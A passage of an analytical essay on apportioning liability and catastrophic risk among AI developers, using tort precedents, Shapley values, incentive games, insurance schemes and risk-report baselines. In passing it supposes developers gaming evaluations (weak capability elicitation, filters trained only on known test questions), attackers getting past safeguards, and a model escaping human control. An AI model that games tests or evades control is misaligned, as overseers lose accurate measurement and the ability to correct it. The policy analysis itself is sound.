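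The same uncertainty could arise after an attack if nobody could tell whether the attackers had used A's model or B's, especially if the models were open-weights and the attackers ran them on their own machines. Records from a hosted service might settle the question and make market shares unnecessary. Without such records, a developer might have to pay for an attack that may have had nothing to do with its model, and the errors could not cancel out over many cases because there would be only one catastrophe. This is a serious objection to dividing liability by market share. It matters much less for dividing a risk in advance, because a risk estimate is supposed to include a one-in-ten chance of being the source.

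Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, finds it odd that both hunters were liable for everything when only one of them hit anybody, while each drug company in a case like Sindell's owes only a part. The reasons for holding the companies liable are stronger, because every company has probably injured some of the women. Two developers whose models might each have been the one used in a single attack are closer to the hunters.

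The court also limited the market to DES that companies had sold for preventing miscarriage, because other sales could not have harmed Sindell. A developer's share of all AI users would be a much cruder measure of its share of a biological risk.

### Asbestos and the employers who could not pay

In *Fairchild*, nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's mesothelioma. The House of Lords held the employers liable but did not decide how much each owed. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect all the damages from any one defendant, who can then claim contributions from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The final payments are the same under both rules if every defendant can pay, but many former employers of asbestos workers no longer existed.

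The case of Mr Patterson, a worker exposed to asbestos by four employers, shows how much the choice of liability rule could matter. Two of the employers, accounting for 83.22% of the exposure time, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. Under several liability, the other two would together pay about 17% of the damages, split equally. Under joint and several liability, either of them could have to pay all the damages, although each was responsible for only about 8% of the exposure.

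In May 2006, the House of Lords chose several liability for Patterson's case and two others in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd*. Mesothelioma is an indivisible injury, so the court could not assign part of the disease to each employer. Lord Hoffmann instead treated the risk itself as the damage. He argued that chances can be divided, as in a raffle, where someone who buys a whole book of tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He expected length of exposure to be the most practical measure, with allowances for its intensity and the type of asbestos.

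Lord Hoffmann thought this would "smooth the roughness of the justice" in making employers pay for a disease they might not have caused. He drew an analogy with the DES cases, in which the highest courts of California and New York had already confirmed that each drug maker owed only its own share, even if that left a plaintiff without full compensation.

According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Compensation Act 2006*, the decision caused a major public outcry. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma within the year. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes each negligent employer jointly and severally liable for the whole damage. When employers claim contributions from one another, courts must still consider how long each exposed the victim, unless the employers agree on another basis or the court finds a different basis more appropriate. Proportional shares therefore still applied among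 the employers, but the victim no longer bore the risk that one of them could not pay. The act also allowed for a scheme to reimburse employers who cannot collect a contribution because another employer's insurer cannot pay.

The reversal has produced some severe results. Oliphant cites *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), in which an employer had to pay all the damages although it was responsible for only 15% of the victim's exposure. The rest came from asbestos in the general environment. Since the act covers only mesothelioma, *Barker* still applies to lung cancer caused by asbestos. The At Work Partnership's *Legal News* reported that the claimant in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016) could recover only part of the damages.

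Under an arrangement like Parliament's, A and B in the three-developer example could each be responsible to the public for the whole risk of 9 in 1,000 and still use shares of 4.5 in 1,000 to decide how much each should contribute to reducing it.

### Why the asbestos cases were easier

*Barker*, like *Sindell*, dealt with uncertainty about who had caused the harm. The trial judge had described either employer's actions as sufficient to cause the illness. Lord Hoffmann corrected him, because either employer's asbestos might have had nothing to do with it. If each had been sufficient, the court would not have needed a special rule.

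In the case of A and B, the cause would be certain if attackers used both models and either would have been enough. Lord Hoffmann saw no reason to reduce a defendant's liability for harm it had actually caused just because somebody else had caused it too. *Solidary Obligations*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, describes the same approach across Europe, where wrongdoers are each liable for all the damage they both caused, even if they acted independently. *Barker* is therefore a precedent for dividing liability when nobody knows which model the attackers used, but not for halving a developer's liability because a rival's model was also a cause.

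The mathematics was easier too. Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, treat the asbestos risk in *Fairchild* as additive. If each year of exposure adds the same probability p, ten years with one employer add 10p and thirty years with another add 30p, whether or not the other employer also exposed the worker. The standalone risks and the but-for estimates are then the same, and both give shares of a quarter and three quarters, so the judges never had to choose between them. For A and B, the two measures differ so much that the shares depend almost entirely on which one is used.

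*Barker* is still a useful guide to which causes to group together. Lord Hoffmann limited the special rule to causes that work by the same mechanism. Different kinds of asbestos dust could go into one calculation, but he would have excluded lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. Applied to developers, this limit would put A and B in one group and leave C out. Dividing each hazard separately makes the same separation, which is how it avoids giving C too small a share.

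Lord Bingham had also argued in *Fairchild* against insisting on the usual but-for test of causation, because it would have let an employer escape mesothelioma claims entirely by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to asbestos. A but-for estimate could give the same immunity to a developer that releases a dangerous model only after a competitor has done so.

### When the question is how much each one did

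The *Principles of European Tort Law* have different rules for the two kinds of uncertainty. Article 3:103 applies when any of several activities could have caused all the damage and nobody knows which did. Each activity then counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it was responsible. Article 3:105 applies when no single activity caused all the damage and nobody can work out how much each contributed. The activities likely to have contributed are then presumed to have caused equal shares.

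Equal division is then a way to proceed without knowing how much each party contributed. For AI, it would suit a harm that accumulates, such as a wave of fraud carried out with many companies' models. It suits the biological attack less well because either A's or B's model could be enough for the whole attack. The argument for giving A and B equal shares is that the analyst knows they are interchangeable.

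Climate change is the largest accumulating harm of this kind. States and companies have defended themselves against responsibility for it by pointing to its many causes, but recent rulings show that this defence does not necessarily succeed (Nollkaemper 2023, *Causation Puzzles in International Climate Litigation*). Each emitter's contribution is easier to estimate than in most such cases, because carbon dioxide from different places mixes in the atmosphere and the warming it causes is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. An emitter's share of those emissions is therefore a reasonable measure of its share of that warming.

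The probability of an extreme event is harder to divide because it can rise faster than the temperature. Suppose two countries have emitted equal amounts, and the yearly chance of a certain heatwave is 1% without their emissions, 2% with only one country's emissions and 4% with both. These invented figures show how the methods give different results.

| Method | Each country's figure | Sum |
|---|---|---|
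| But-for estimate | 2 percentage points | 4 |
| Standalone risk | 1 percentage point | 2 |
| Proportional to emissions | 1.5 percentage points | 3 |

The countries together raised the chance by 3 percentage points, and only the proportional figures add up to that. The but-for estimates add up to more, whereas those for A and B add up to less than their combined effect. Emissions also seem a natural basis for the shares because the harm physically depends on them, but someone still has to choose the period. Counting from 1990 instead of 1850 reduces the shares of countries that industrialised early.

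A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, but no known unit of AI activity produces the same amount of catastrophic risk whichever company it comes from. Counting conversations would not work, for example, because a thousand harmless ones do not add up to a biological attack.

### What to measure for AI developers

Suppose an analyst measures A and B in several ways and uses each result to divide the biological risk of 9 in 1,000 between them. The measurements below are invented. Determined attackers can get past the safeguards of both models, so either model is still enough for the attack.

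| Quantity | A's amount | B's amount | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 million | 100 million | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Training compute, in relative units | 4 | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Score on a test of dangerous biology | 80 | 60 | 5.14 | 3.86 |
| Harmful requests that get past safeguards | 10% | 30% | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Standalone risk | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A's share varies from 2.25 to 7.2, although every row describes the same two models and the same risk. A developer with any influence over the choice of quantity would favour the one that gives it the smallest share.

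The number of users is a fairly good measure of a company's share of the risk from accidents. If one user in a million receives dangerous health advice, a company with three times as many users will have about three times as many of these accidents. It is a poor measure for the biological attack, where a handful of users create nearly all the risk. It also fails to capture the risk that a model used only by the company's own staff could escape human control. For the attack, the equivalent of the market in *Sindell* would be use by people who might attempt one, but nobody can count those people reliably.

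Companies could lower their user counts by counting accounts instead of people, or by leaving out customers who reach the model through another firm's product. Better safeguards would not reduce a developer's share of users unless they drove customers away. The developer would benefit only if the safeguards reduced the total risk, and it would share that benefit with its rivals.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to check because large training runs need chips and electricity that can be traced. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use it to determine which models bring extra duties. But compute is only loosely related to danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer calculations, and a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A developer can also let a model reason for longer during use,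 which increases its ability without more training compute. Safety training also uses compute, so a developer could slightly increase its share by training its model for longer to refuse dangerous requests.

A test of dangerous capability comes closer to what matters, but proportional shares need a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose someone could score 50 on the biology test just by guessing. If the analyst subtracts 50 from both scores, A has 30 and B has 10, and A's share rises from 5.14 to 6.75 even though only the starting point of the scale has changed. Also, ability beyond the level that the attackers need may not add to this risk.

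A developer that runs its own tests could also put little effort into eliciting its model's capabilities. If models are tested without safeguards, a developer gets no credit for filters that block dangerous answers, but does get credit for removing dangerous material from the training data if that makes the model less able to help.

Improving safeguards directly lowers a developer's share only if shares are proportional to the weakness of safeguards. If B reduced the proportion of harmful requests that get through from 30% to 10%, its share would fall from 6.75 to 4.5. But if the attackers could use A's model instead, the total would still be 9, and A's share would double from 2.25 to 4.5 even though A had changed nothing. B would get credit for an improvement that had not yet made anyone safer. The improvement may still be worth encouraging, since the risk will fall only if both developers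 improve, but the shares would mislead a reader who did not also see the total.

This measure could also unfairly give the largest share to a model too weak to help an attacker, if that model answered every dangerous question badly instead of refusing. A developer that knew the test questions could train its filters to block those and little else. Secret tests by an outside body would be harder to game, though the results would still depend on how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards.

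A model's capability, its safeguards and who can reach it need to be considered together, which standalone risk does in principle. It is the most defensible of the five quantities, provided that the analyst estimates it with safeguards in place and divides the risk from each hazard separately. Much of the necessary information would be available if other developers published analyses of absolute risk like those in Anthropic's *Risk Reports*. A developer could still understate its risk, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a false figure for compute.

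Dividing each hazard separately also gives a developer full credit for reducing a risk that it alone creates. If C halved its hazard from 3 to 1.5, its share would fall by 1.5. If the total were divided equally, C's share would fall only from 4 to 3.5, and A and B would receive two thirds of the credit.

Not every hazard can be divided in proportion to standalone risk. D and E each have a standalone risk of zero because their models are dangerous only together, so the formula would require dividing zero by zero. The analyst would have to use another rule for that hazard, such as equal division or the Shapley value.

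## What each rule does to the incentive to take care

If the shares of a risk determine what developers have to pay, they also affect how large the risk is. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to spend money on preventing it, so the size of the risk can't be taken as given when dividing it. Ideally, a rule would lead every developer to take each precaution that is worth its cost to society.

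Suppose A and B each choose whether to be careful. Care costs each 30, and a harm of 100 occurs if either is careless. Both should be careful, because 60 spent on care prevents a loss of 100. As in the law of negligence, a careful developer owes no damages. The table shows what each developer pays for care and damages together.

| Conduct | Total cost to society | A and B pay, but-for liability | A and B pay, Shapley rule |
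|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Only A careful | 130 | 30 and 100 | 30 and 100 |
| Only B careful | 130 | 100 and 30 | 100 and 30 |
| Both careless | 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

Under but-for liability, a careless developer pays for the harm that its own care would have prevented. If both are careless, neither pays, because the harm would have occurred even if one of them had taken care. Each developer therefore does best by copying the other. If A expects B to be careful, carelessness would cost A 100 and care only 30. If A expects B to be careless, care still costs 30 but carelessness costs nothing. This gives two Nash equilibria, both careful and both careless, in which neither developer can gain by changing its conduct alone. The careless outcome is worse for society but better for the developers, who each save 30 and leave the victims to bear the whole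 loss.

Under the Shapley rule, which averages what each developer adds over all possible orders of arrival, two careless developers pay 50 each. Taking care then costs each developer less than being careless, whatever the other does. The NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was necessary to some sufficient set of conditions, makes both developers liable for the harm. The victims can collect only 100 in total, so if A and B split the bill equally, each pays 50, as under the Shapley rule.

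The split need not be equal. Suppose a proportional rule makes A pay 80 and B pay 20 when both are careless. B would rather pay 20 than spend 30 on care, but A would rather spend 30 than pay 80. Once A is careful, B would owe the full 100, so B becomes careful too. Both would stay careless only if neither owed more than 30, which is impossible because their shares sum to 100. A proportional rule can therefore encourage care even if it measures risk badly, as long as careful developers owe nothing.

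### Shavell's result and its exception

Shavell (1980) showed in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* that the careful outcome is always stable under but-for liability. A developer that expects all the others to be careful expects to pay for all the harm from its own carelessness, because none of that harm would have happened otherwise. Many economists concluded that courts did not need a wider test of causation to give people the right incentives. Wright objected in 1985 that courts had nevertheless imposed liability when several causes were each enough to cause the harm, which he considered a failure of Shavell's theory.

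Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, accept Shavell's result but show that a wasteful outcome can also be stable. In their model, each party chooses a precaution, and a harm function gives the loss for every combination of choices. Due care is the combination that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm. When two parties choose how much care to take, but-for liability can permit a wasteful outcome if the harm function is submodular, meaning that one party's carelessness adds less harm when the other is careless too. But-for estimates fall short of the total risk under the same condition, applied to a developer's presence instead of its carelessness. If carelessness adds more harm when the other party is also careless, as it would for D and E, whose models are dangerous only together, every stable outcome under but-for liability is efficient.

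In their example, two firms may pollute a river. 100 fish die if both pollute, 70 if only one does, and none if neither does. Each fish is worth 1, and clean production costs each firm 49. When both pollute, each is the but-for cause of only 30 deaths. If each is liable only for those deaths, it would rather pay 30 than 49, and together they pay 60 for a loss of 100. Each firm's Shapley value is 50, the average of 70 and 30, and liability for that amount is just enough to make clean production worthwhile.

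A submodular harm function makes the careless outcome possible, but whether it occurs also depends on what care costs. In the earlier models with five developers, suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that careful developers create no risk. If each careless developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but-for liability permits a wasteful careless outcome only if care costs each developer between about $9.6 billion and $9.8 billion. If the developers share a 4% risk and each adds an independent 0.2%, the range is $1.9 billion to $9.9 billion. Lando and Schweizer likewise expect the problem to be less serious when accidents are unlikely and not highly correlated.

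They also prove that, for any number of parties, every stable outcome is efficient if the careless parties always owe at least the full loss that their carelessness caused. The Shapley rule and the NESS test satisfy this condition when the parties act simultaneously. So does joint liability for the whole harm, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recommends when several parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible injury.

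Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test because it allows for degrees of causation, satisfies attractive fairness conditions and takes account of harm that one party's carelessness prevents. Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, which would kill the patient, but a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets sicker for lack of treatment. If death counts as a loss of 10 and the illness as a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley value is 5 and the nurse's is −4. Since nobody can owe a negative amount and the actual loss is only 1, the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays for the illness and the doctor, whose mistake was far more dangerous, pays nothing. Lando and Schweizer had found no real cases of this kind. For interchangeable models such as A's and B's, the two rules give equally good incentives.

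### When one developer moves first

Lando and Schweizer do not predict which of two stable outcomes will occur. In the game with A and B, under but-for liability, care costs A less than carelessness if A thinks there is more than a 30% chance that B will be careful. A would therefore choose care if it considered B equally likely to be careful or careless. However, Lando and Schweizer cite experiments with similar games in which most people at first made the choice that corresponds to carelessness and only gradually moved towards the efficient outcome.

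Care is less likely if A chooses first and B can see A's choice. If A is careless, B will be careless too, since care would cost B 30 and carelessness would cost it nothing. A can foresee this, so it also expects to pay nothing if it is careless. Under but-for liability, the only rational outcome is then for both developers to be careless. The competitor clauses of 2025, in which developers announce in advance that they may follow a rival, could help produce this outcome.

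Lando and Schweizer mainly analyse simultaneous choices, but suggest that when one party acts first, holding only that party liable may be enough. A would then owe 100 for being careless, whatever B did next. This rule is harder to apply to AI models, because developers can change a model's safeguards after release. A might release a model with weak safeguards, strengthen them, and then weaken them again after B has weakened its own.

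The Shapley rule also encourages care when one developer moves first, but it can lead a developer to waste money if its rival is beyond the court's reach. Suppose B is in another country and will be careless whatever happens. If A still has to pay 50 for being careless, it will spend 30 on care that prevents nothing. A court could excuse A because care would be useless, but A would then have an incentive to exaggerate how determined B is to be careless.

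In Lando and Schweizer's model, the cost of care depends only on a party's own choice. In a race between AI companies, being more careful than a rival can also mean losing customers to it. Suppose a developer loses 40 in business if it takes care and its rival does not. If both are careless, the Shapley rule charges each 50, but switching to care would cost 30 + 40 = 70. Both may therefore stay careless even though their payments cover the whole harm. A rule that charged each 100 would make care the cheaper choice again. Victims cannot collect the same damages twice, so the extra payment would have to be a fine or a fee.

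### When courts cannot judge care

A court can excuse careful developers only if it can tell who was careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also argues that secrecy at many AI laboratories makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to establish.

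Liability can also weaken developers' incentive to take care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that it discourages them from investigating their models' dangers, because the evidence may later help people who sue them. Liability can also reward the riskier choice of releasing a model's weights, because victims may then be unable to prove which model the attackers used. This is even harder to prove when several developers offer interchangeable models.

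When it is unclear which developer caused a harm, dividing liability by probability can preserve the incentive to take care. Suppose three developers are equally likely to have supplied the model used in an attack. A court that requires a probability above 50% would hold none of them liable, but a proportional rule would charge each a third of the damages. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) found that liability in proportion to the probability of causation leads to socially ideal behaviour in such cases.

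Strict liability applies even to careful defendants, so courts don't have to judge how much care each one took. But Guttel and Leshem show in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* that dividing strict liability in proportion to responsibility distorts incentives. Injurers take too much care when precautions work best together, because they compete to reduce their shares, and too little when one precaution can replace another.

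Suppose D and E would cause a harm of 100 only if both were careless, and taking care costs 60. One of them should take care. If strict liability splits the harm equally, each would rather pay 50 than 60, so neither takes care. Charging each the full 100 that its care would have prevented would fix this. Equal shares therefore work for careless developers whose models are interchangeable, but can fail under strict liability when the models are dangerous only together.

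### Catastrophes that no developer could pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that carelessness by A or B would create a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, for an expected harm of $100 billion, and that care costs each developer $30 billion. This is the earlier game with each unit worth $1 billion. If each company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss from carelessness is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion. Carelessness is then cheaper than care under every rule for dividing damages. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

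Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability because a developer can avoid all liability by showing that it was careful. In one example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
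|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. If the advanced regime were enough to avoid liability for negligence, the company would adopt it instead, because it would cost $50 million, while the basic regime and the risk of bankruptcy together cost $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. But on these figures, a company that cared only about money would not spend $200 million on safety when it could keep the basic regime and bear the $60 million.

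The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Developers that contributed to the same AI model would be jointly liable and could claim contributions from one another according to their roles in causing the harm. The bill has no special rule for rivals whose separate models would each have been enough to cause the harm, and it does not require insurance. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from some claims over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A careless developer that met these conditions could owe nothing for the harms covered,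 even if its rival had been careful.

If the other frontier developers had to cover what a bankrupt one could not pay, as Friedman proposes, they would have a reason to monitor one another. In the $10 trillion example, suppose A alone is careless and has three careful rivals, each also worth $1 trillion. Each of the four would expect to lose $10 billion, for a total of $40 billion. Care would cost A only $30 billion, so all four could gain if the rivals helped pay for it. With only one rival, the expected losses would total $20 billion, less than the cost of care.

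Each rival might still wait for the others to pay, and the catastrophe would bankrupt all four. Friedman suggests dividing the unpaid damages among the companies according to their riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, parameter count and AI revenue. Such a formula ignores safeguards, so the incentive to improve them would have to come from other terms of the scheme or from pressure by rivals. Friedman would discourage companies from relying on rivals' money mainly by requiring the responsible company to use up its own funds first, though he allows exceptions.

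### Charging for risk in advance

Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, therefore proposes charging developers while they can still pay, through punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the actual injury. If a model caused a limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the larger risk it had taken. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is about 100 expected deaths from the first risk and 8,000 from the second.

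Whether developers could pay these damages depends on how common near misses are. To account for a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the damages for each near miss would have to be $1 trillion if there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, or $10 billion if there were a thousand. According to Weil, $10 billion was roughly the most that existing insurance policies covered in 2024. He accepts that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few near misses. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore impose the largest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

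With several developers, the court also has to decide whether to deduct the risk that a rival would have created anyway. Suppose attackers use A's model and nearly succeed, when B's model would have served them equally well. If the court deducts B's risk, A pays no punitive damages, and neither would B in the opposite case. Charging in advance would then lead to the same careless outcome as the original game. If the court makes no deduction, the developer whose model the attackers used pays the damages. If attackers choose A's model three times in four, the charges for a total risk of 100 would average 75 for A and 25 for B. These charges add up to the whole risk, so in the simple game the only stable outcome is for both developers to take care. This division does not require predicting the attackers' preferences, as an advance estimate of who will cause a catastrophe does, because the near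 misses would reveal them.

Compulsory insurance would also make developers pay before a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a company that could not pay for the full harm has little reason to buy cover for the part it would never have to pay. If the law requires it to insure, it pays for the expected losses over time through premiums that reflect its risk. Weil adds that insurers may take the danger more seriously than some developers do. But an insurer prices only what its customer might owe. Under but-for liability, A's insurer could charge almost nothing to cover the biological attack if it expected B's model to remain equally dangerous.

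This problem would disappear if the law made A and B jointly liable for the whole attack and one insurer covered both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier companies, like one that American nuclear operators use. Such an insurer would save nothing if only A improved its safeguards but would avoid the entire loss if B did too, so it would have a reason to require care from both before insuring either. If the companies shared a flaw, the insurer would still have little unaffected business to absorb the loss, so it might have to pass part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which use their money to cover losses from a disaster.

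A government could instead charge each developer a fee for the risk it creates, whether or not anything goes wrong. Weil supports such taxes for carbon but prefers liability for AI because nobody can reliably measure a model's danger before it does harm. He also argues that a victim of AI will usually be able to identify the system responsible. This helps less when any one of several systems would have been enough for the attack, because knowing which one the attackers used does little to show which developers could have prevented it.

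A fee would also need a rule for overlapping risks. In the game with A and B, two careless developers would each pay nothing under a fee based on but-for estimates, 50 under one based on Shapley values, and 100 under one based on absolute risk. The fee based on absolute risk could offset the business that a careful developer loses to a careless rival. But if some risk remained even after both had taken every worthwhile precaution, this fee would charge for the same risk twice and might drive useful models off the market.

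## Reports and limits that count the whole risk

A regulator needs estimates from developers whether it charges for risk or limits it, and the kind of estimate it asks for matters a great deal. Suppose the regulator in the three-developer example asks for but-for estimates and forbids any developer to add more than 1 in 1,000. A and B each report 0 and pass. C reports 3 in 1,000 and has to improve its model or withdraw it. The limit affects only C, the least dangerous developer, and the biological risk of 9 in 1,000 remains.

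A ceiling on standalone risk would catch A and B, because each would report 9. But it limits each developer separately, so the total still depends on how many there are. Five independent developers, each at a ceiling of 1%, create a total risk of 4.9%, and fifty would create 39.5%. To keep the total for five developers at 1%, the regulator would have to set each ceiling at about 0.2%.

Standalone estimates are still much more informative than but-for estimates. If no models are dangerous only in combination, and no developer makes another's models safer, the total risk is at least the largest standalone risk and at most the sum of them all. For A, B and C, that is between 9 and 21. Their but-for estimates of 0, 0 and 3 show only that the total is at least 3.

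### Baselines with and without AI

A regulator could get figures close to standalone risks by requiring a baseline that leaves out competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "pre-AI" for a baseline, such as the technology of 2023, that excludes modern AI systems, and "post-AI" for one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a pre-AI baseline, A and B would each report 9, whatever the other did.

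With a post-AI baseline, the permitted risk can grow without limit, as in the earlier example of sixty small releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models with existing ones could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A rule that let each release raise the current risk by a fixed percentage would have this effect. At 5% per release, the risk would double about every 14 releases and be more than eleven times as high after fifty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Limiting each release to a fixed absolute increase would make the growth linear instead of exponential, but would not stop it.

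A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that it could put a developer at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. The forum's members are frontier developers, so they have an interest in this argument, but the same collective action problem led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

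The forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment has raised the chance of a biological attack without AI from 1 to 3 in 1,000 since 2023, and A's model raises it further to 12 in 1,000. A appears to add 11 if the comparison is with 2023, but 2 of those come from the equipment. It is better to compare with today's risk without AI, which gives 9. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, first estimating the risk of each scenario without language models from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimating how much the models add. This comparison will probably become harder as AI spreads, because fewer people will work without it, leaving less recent evidence of what people can do unaided.

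A fixed baseline also helps little if a company uses it only to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined such a baseline with its competitor clause. Under this kind of policy, A and B could both correctly classify their models as dangerous and still release them with weak protection.

As a possible compromise, the forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to know what it is. If every developer kept this promise, standards would not fall, but they would not have to rise either, so the risk from A and B could stay at 9. One irresponsible newcomer could also lower the standard that the others have to meet.

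### Absolute and marginal risk side by side

Reporting absolute and marginal risk together would show how much a developer's risk overlaps with its rivals'. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its rewritten policy, covers both. But Anthropic defines "absolute" risk as the risk across the industry if all AI developers had models and practices like its own, which differs from both the total risk and the risk from Anthropic's models alone.

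In the three-developer example, A would report an absolute risk of 9 under this definition, because more models like A's would give the same attackers nothing new. C would report 3 if three developers like C would all fail together, and about 9 if they would fail independently. None of the developers would report the actual total of 12. The definition is useful for testing whether a developer's practices would be safe if everyone adopted them, which a but-for estimate cannot show, but it does not measure the risk from the actual mix of developers.

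Anthropic rated the risks in words, from "very low" for automated research to "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, it gave one rating for both marginal and absolute risk. This was reasonable because it judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help much with such weapons, and a model that gives no help adds no risk, whatever other developers are doing. The two ratings should differ once several developers have models that can help, and a scale of a few words may be too coarse to show by how much.

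The many numbers in the report describe the model and its safeguards. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology on which people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic also predicted that highly effective, publicly known ways around its stronger safeguards would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and later reported that it knew of none in more than six months. These figures are evidence about the risk, but a regulator cannot add them up across companies.

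The verbal ratings are also hard to verify. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, among other problems.

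By August, Anthropic had raised several of its risk ratings. Its rating for automated research was now "low" instead of "very low", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported the same change for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, after recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also corrected a February rating from "very low" to "low" because it had discovered that its biological filters had been off for some contractors' conversations. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) put the number of conversations at 133 million. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised the real-world risk, but it now considered other undiscovered gaps more likely.

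If a report doesn't define its risk ratings, readers cannot tell whether "low" means twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. Suppose "very low" covers anything from 0.01% to 1%. If five developers with independent risks all gave themselves that rating, the total risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 4.9%.

The August report did include some probabilities. Mowshowitz describes its estimates for novel biological weapons as follows:

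| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Somebody uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% to 20% |

For one group, multiplying these ranges gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave overall figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is what the ranges imply for about ten such groups. He thinks several of the estimates are too low, and objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

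An analyst dividing this risk among developers would need the chance of success without AI, with Anthropic's models alone, with rivals' models alone, and with all of them. Each developer could estimate the same steps under the same four conditions. A regulator could then see which step caused any disagreement, which is impossible if one company reports only "low" and another only "very low".

### A ceiling for the whole industry

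A regulator could instead cap the whole industry's risk and use that cap to work out limits for individual developers. If the cap for a hazard is 3 in 1,000 and there are two developers, the right limit for each depends on how their risks overlap.

| Relationship between the two developers' models | Standalone limit for each that keeps the total at 3 |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable, so the same attacks would succeed with either | 3 |
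| Able to cause separate catastrophes | 1.5 |
| Dangerous only together | No standalone limit is enough |

Developers of interchangeable models need a common standard instead of separate quotas. If A and B both reduced their standalone risks from 9 to 3, the total biological risk would fall to 3. If only A did, attackers would use B's model and the total would stay at 9.

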